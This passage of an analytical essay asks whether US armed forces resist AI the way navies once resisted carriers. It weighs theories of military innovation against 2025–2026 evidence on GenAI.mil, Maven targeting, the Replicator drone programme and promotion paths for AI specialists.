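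By this reasoning, AI will change armed forces broadly and late. Ding and Dafoe think that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, the change could take until around the 2050s. They base that date on one historical case, and they cite evidence that more recent general-purpose technologies have produced benefits sooner. Unlike a dynamo, AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, such as writing the software that connects it to older systems. Armed forces would still have to decide who has authority to act on its advice and which officers to promote for using it well.

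Ding and Dafoe's theory predicts slow adoption even without resistance. A service may be willing to use AI but lack the data, engineers or procedures, so slow adoption alone cannot show that the resistance argument is right. The two explanations differ on where delays should occur. If incumbents are the obstacle, a service should adopt AI readily for supply and paperwork but slowly where it threatens established careers. If Ding and Dafoe are right, adoption should also be slow in uses that threaten no careers, and faster in countries where many people in the civilian economy know the technology.

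Ding and Dafoe support this last point by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian army had few electrical engineers or firms to draw on, and it lost the battle of Tannenberg in 1914 partly because of poor communications. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. They infer that general backwardness can't explain the gap in electrification. The submarine comparison is imperfect, since Russia's boats depended on German engines and Ding and Dafoe have no common scale for measuring the two gaps.

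The US Navy's adoption of radio is a clear case of resistance. The navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Captains out of contact with land had made their own decisions, and radio let officials ashore interfere. So a general-purpose technology can meet resistance even when it doesn't threaten any particular weapon. This suggests that resistance to AI could come from commanders and staff officers whose judgement it might replace or call into question, whatever ships or aircraft they use.

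### Private firms

Private companies lead the development of AI, and Daniels thinks the Pentagon struggles to keep up with them because of how it buys technology. Some firms have also been unwilling to sell. Horowitz noted in 2018 that DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, refused to work with armed forces. The political scientist Andreas Kruck describes the United States trying a series of ways to control military innovation that depends on corporate experts. A service may therefore lack a useful AI system because of a contract or a company's policy, rather than because senior officers resisted it.

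The carrier case differs less from AI than it first appears. Van Tol finds little exchange between civil and naval aviation in the early 1920s, but a good deal later. Commercial firms often adopted new technology before the Army and Navy did, because contracting rules slowed the services. Moffett's bureau brought the firms' advances into naval aircraft and paid for engine research. Still, the Navy specified and bought aircraft built for its own decks, while an armed service that rents a general AI model has less say over its design.

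### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz uses carriers as one of the main cases in his adoption-capacity theory, a general theory of how military innovations spread. In this theory, who adopts an innovation depends on its financial and organisational demands. The financial demand depends on unit cost and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational demand rises when an innovation disrupts what a service sees as its central task or lowers the status of its leading people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

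Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's 2010 book, distinguishes the financial cost of a military innovation from the reorganisation it requires. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to take up. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA never did. Carrier warfare was expensive and also required major reorganisation. After 1945 most naval powers did not try to copy the American carrier fleet. They allied with the United States, gave up competing at sea, or bought submarines and missiles to use against carriers.

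This makes the carrier an extreme case and a poor guide to AI in general. An air force would have to change very little to use software that sorts drone video, which was the aim of the Pentagon's Project Maven, but a lot to replace a fighter wing with a swarm of armed drones. Horowitz says his theory needs adapting before anyone applies it to AI, because it explains the spread of whole ways of fighting, and in 2018 he saw no use of AI that qualified as one. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight, because an analyst must judge how much disruption a new system will cause, and that depends on how the service decides to use it.

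### Drones and careers

A defender of the analogy can reply that AI will reach the battlefield inside particular machines, some of which compete with existing ones. An uncrewed aircraft that can do a fighter's job threatens pilots, and an uncrewed vessel threatens officers who expect to command ships. Horowitz raises the possibility that swarms could make large platforms look costly and obsolete. The carrier was itself one application of the aircraft, which was one application of the combustion engine, so the carrier can be a sound analogy for armed drones even if it is not one for AI in general.

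One reason drones may meet more resistance than carriers did is that an uncrewed vessel creates no captain's post. Each new carrier brought new commands for aviators, so Moffett could offer ambitious officers a reason to move into aviation. A navy could treat commanding fifty uncrewed boats as equal to commanding a destroyer, but it would have to decide to do so, and promotion boards would have to accept the two as equal.

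This reply still covers only part of the subject. Many uncrewed systems are steered by a person and contain little AI, so a pilot who opposes them is not opposing AI. Much military AI also has nothing to do with vehicles.

### The trouble with a famous success

Even if AI resembled the carrier perfectly, the problem of hindsight that O'Neil raised would remain. To learn how often resistance is a mistake, one would also need to study the new weapons that services rightly rejected and those they embraced and later regretted, but few books cover these cases.

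Studying only successful innovations makes every sceptic look like an obstacle. Moffett championed the rigid airship as well as the carrier, and the Navy built two airships, Akron and Macon, that could launch and recover small fighters in flight. Moffett died when Akron crashed at sea in April 1933. Macon was lost two years later, and the Navy built no more. The officers who had doubted the airship were right, though their reasons may have sounded much like those of officers who doubted the carrier.

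The cases studied are also skewed towards weapons. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of sixty military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not include electricity. Readers of a literature built on ships, tanks and missiles will naturally expect AI to behave like those weapons.

Other comparisons lead to different expectations. Nuclear propulsion gave submarines far greater endurance, and the US Navy eventually made its entire submarine force nuclear after Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The technology strengthened an existing branch of the Navy, whose officers had good reason to want it. Still, the Navy twice passed over the programme's abrasive head, Hyman Rickover, for promotion to rear admiral, and promoted him only under pressure from the Senate. It later gave up nuclear cruisers, largely because of their cost.

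GPS is a closer analogy than the carrier for everyday uses of AI. It helped every service and threatened few powerful officers, yet in the 1991 Gulf War American units had so few military receivers that many relied on commercial ones. A technology that is useful to every service can lack a strong patron in any one of them. For AI in logistics or maintenance, neglect seems a more likely danger than sabotage by incumbents.

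### Are carriers the new battleships?

Critics of the modern US Navy often say that the carrier has become what the battleship once was, an expensive ship that admirals cannot bear to give up. Submarines and long-range missiles threaten carriers, and cheap drones may add to the danger. Horowitz found that most countries prefer to counter carriers.

The usual rebuttal is that a weapon can be vulnerable without being obsolete. Carriers were vulnerable even when they were most dominant. King reports that 20 of Japan's 26 carriers were sunk during the war, and he calls vulnerability the carrier's only weakness, one to be met by surrounding it with other ships. The battleship lost its place because aircraft could destroy an enemy fleet from much farther away. A critic who makes the same case against the carrier has to name a replacement that can do its work, including providing air cover far from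 friendly airfields, which anti-ship missiles do not provide.

The rebuttal is weaker on whether a navy can replace the carriers it loses. The United States lost five carriers and six escort carriers in the Second World War and could absorb these losses because its yards were completing many more. A large carrier now takes years to build. A navy that cannot replace its losses may have to keep its carriers out of the enemy's range, where they would be of little use even if nothing else had taken over their job.

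## Are armed forces resisting AI now?

The American record up to late 2026 roughly fits the resistance argument. The armed forces have adopted AI quickly for office work and slowly where it could replace pilots or ships' crews. But the slow adoption has several causes, and threatened careers are only part of the explanation.

### Office work

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. The following June, in a talk transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people now used AI every day. The December figure covers AI use before the site launched.

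The second figure is probably too high. Two weeks later CDAO (2026), the Pentagon office that runs the site, reported that just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. Unless many of Michael's daily users were on other AI tools, nearly everyone who had ever tried the site would have to be returning every day. By September officials had a more useful weekly count, which showed more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). About half a million people were heavy users (Harper, 2026). Even if the June figure is discounted, this is very fast growth for a government computer system.

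Michael's explanation is that staff already used AI at home, so the Pentagon did not have to win them over. At work, they had lacked an obvious place to find it and clear rules for using it. This fits Ding and Dafoe's view that armed forces adopt a general-purpose technology faster when civilians already know it, but not their expectation that adoption will be slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that moving the Pentagon's AI office into its research branch could slow adoption, but that has not happened for office tools.

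User counts measure access better than adoption, which also requires training and new ways of working. Michael said 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training, about one for every thirty of the daily users he claimed. He also said staff could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, but Fortune (2026) noted that the quality of such work was still unproven. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) puts the Pentagon ahead of most large companies. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, works for Google Public Sector, which helped build the site.

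### Targeting

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, brings AI much closer to combat. It analyses images and other data to help military staffs find and process targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) repeats figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The official said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000.

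These figures come from one official, and "processed" could mean anything from spotting a vehicle to preparing a strike on it. Michael said in June that a specialist group draws up target lists without AI, and that AI can then help choose when to strike. Both accounts can be true only if most of the processing happens after people have picked the targets.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That is far below 5,000 a day, which suggests that aircraft, munitions or human approval limited the pace more than software did. Steckler argues that the faster strikes neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. Maven speeds up work that targeting staffs already did for the same commanders, so few officers had a career reason to oppose it.

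### The Apache and the Shadow

For AI that might replace crewed machines, Steckler's paper is the most detailed recent account. He is a former Army aviation officer, and he draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. Taking autonomous drones as his case, he sorts the barriers to adoption into eight kinds:

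- technical problems
- cultural inertia
- bureaucratic processes
- political obstacles
- industrial challenges
- testing and evaluation
- the difficulty of fitting new systems into units
- human oversight of missions

Of the eight barriers, only cultural inertia and some of the political lobbying are the kind of resistance the carrier analogy predicts. Interviews and personal experience can show that all eight exist, but not how much each one delays adoption.

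His main example of cultural inertia is the Army's teaming of Apache attack helicopters with drones, which began well. The Army did this in Iraq in 2006, and the commander of the aviation brigade, A.T. Ball, said that it raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command to fill the gap left by a retiring scout helicopter. The Shadow was supposed to scout ahead of the Apache and mark targets for it, much as navies had first used aircraft to spot for battleship guns.

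Some senior officers did want to protect crewed aircraft. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, argued against a much larger drone fleet because "you start taking away from manned platforms". But the Shadow drone also had practical faults that more enthusiastic pilots could not have fixed. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews, who were already busy, had to manage it through clumsy controls. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone for reconnaissance.

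The Army nevertheless kept the pairing until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, even though some units deployed without their Shadows. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Army aviation accepted drones in a form that kept the helicopter in charge, and it rewarded units for persisting. If the Army had simply been resisting drones, the Shadow's failures would have been a good excuse to drop it. Reeves changed the routine on Langley's deck within months of finding it too slow, but the Army had no good way for junior officers to report that the Shadow was failing.

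### Replicator and other causes of delay

Career-based resistance is harder to find in Replicator, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that its bureaucratic design was largely to blame. It had no budget of its own and depended on money from the services, so it had to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another its munition. Replicator had far less control over money and requirements than Moffett's bureau had. Steckler suggests that the committee's officers may have lacked technical expertise. He does not report that they favoured familiar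 products to protect existing programmes, though a committee of the services might do so.

American industry was another limit. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000 and use cheap Chinese parts, which the United States restricts in its weapons. One manufacturer said building drones in America costs 100 times as much. If that is even roughly right, the rules on parts could explain most of the price difference, even if no generals opposed drones.

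Congress sometimes blocks change that a service wants, and the older system it protects can itself be a drone. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and buy one better able to survive jamming. Appropriations committees have repeatedly refused.

The technology is also immature. Steckler finds that the best object-recognition models small enough to run on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Ukraine has strong reasons to save manpower, yet it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the available autonomous systems.

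American forces can move quickly when these obstacles are small. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. This is only weak evidence against the resistance argument, because LUCAS competes more with missiles than with pilots.

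A better test would be a mature drone that could take over a pilot's work. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft that Anduril is developing to accompany fighters, may become one. Steckler thinks it will probably soon have the computing power and sensors it needs. If the Air Force then buys it slowly even though money and factories are available, threatened careers will become a more likely explanation for the delay.

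### Who gets promoted?

The evidence for a problem is stronger when it comes to careers, the focus of Rosen's theory. The Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial jobs that go with their rank. The Army has created a career field for AI officers (49B) and another path for robotics technicians. Steckler expects too few officers to meet the graduate-level requirements for 49B, and he notes that the technicians will not serve below brigade level. Participants in an existing programme for Army AI scholars have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole. They may differ from other soldiers in ways that affect promotion, but an ambitious officer would still notice the results.

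In 2024, the Navy created the robotics warfare specialist rating, a job category for enlisted sailors. The rating gives the Navy skilled operators, but enlisted sailors must become officers before they can command a ship or squadron. The table applies Rosen's steps to GenAI.mil and to Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron Three, which the Navy set up in San Diego in 2024 to operate small uncrewed boats.

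| Rosen's step | GenAI.mil | Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron Three |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Staff had better AI at home than at work | Missiles and cheap drones threaten large ships |
| Theory of victory | None of its own | A mixed fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels, unproven in a major naval war |
| New tasks | Few; staff do existing work faster | Scouting with groups of boats that have no crew aboard |
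| Promotion pathway | Not needed | An enlisted rating, but no equivalent of the 1926 act on carrier commands |

GenAI.mil is a reform by Rosen's definition, because it improves tasks that the services already accept. Its rapid spread is therefore weak evidence of whether they would resist an innovation. The squadron is closer to an innovation, but it lacks the step that Rosen considers most important, a separate promotion path. A surface officer who commands it can probably become an admiral only by commanding crewed ships as well. The squadron is also too new for its commanders' later careers to show how promotion boards regard the job.

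The Pentagon has begun to replace scattered acquisition offices with executives who each control a group of programmes, and the Navy has one for robotic and autonomous systems. That official has some of Moffett's control over equipment, but the acquisition role does not include deciding which officers become captains.

### Speed and testing

The Pentagon's civilian leaders are pushing hard for AI. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a funding review. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

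In the memo, Hegseth tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its makers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and because the passage is about management speed, he could also have meant agreement among offices. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the word in the AI sense and reports that the Department of the Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy in July.

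That strategy would also loosen controls. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says the strategy aims to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level". According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), a new AI War Council will pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on sharing data and deploying AI. The Navy also plans to double its number of qualified data and AI engineers by late 2029.

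These orders show the department's top leaders are not resisting AI. But orders alone may bring only the superficial compliance Rosen describes. Hegseth's memo offers special pay and hiring rules for AI specialists but no promotion pathway for officers who learn to fight with AI. It also makes usage a measure of success, alongside effect on missions. Usage is much easier to count, so a unit could score well by using a poor tool heavily. The Army made that mistake when it rewarded commitment to the Shadow.

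Some of the opposition has come from a supplier. Hegseth wanted models free of company restrictions on lawful military use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic insisted on limits covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the administration shut it out of government systems. The military lost access to a leading model over a company's terms, not over officers' careers.

Steckler also wants faster buying, but he would keep testing and oversight and modernise them. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. He argues that untested equipment either endangers soldiers or goes unused because they do not trust it. The Switchblades that Replicator bought had gone through limited early testing and performed poorly against Russian jamming in Ukraine. If he is right, good testing can speed up adoption.

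His examples also include reasonable resistance. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A captain under missile attack had good reason to distrust software that the Navy had not prepared crews to use, though a supporter of the carrier analogy might call the delay clinging to the familiar. The aviators who left their Shadows behind were also right, and the Army would have saved money by listening to them.

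There is also evidence for moving quickly. Steckler himself notes that delays in sending mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan led to hundreds of deaths. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told Steckler that if a drone fails, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, because a failure usually means losing little more than the drone. The same approach would be reckless for a weapon that picks its own targets, or for software that could fail on many ships at once.

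Steckler therefore suggests light field trials for cheap, simple systems and much closer scrutiny for complex ones. This is more sensible than treating all testing as an obstacle, especially for purchases that are hard to reverse. A navy can quickly remove a faulty chatbot, but if it orders a whole class of autonomous ships before trying one at sea, it risks repeating the Taylor Board's mistake with the five small carriers.
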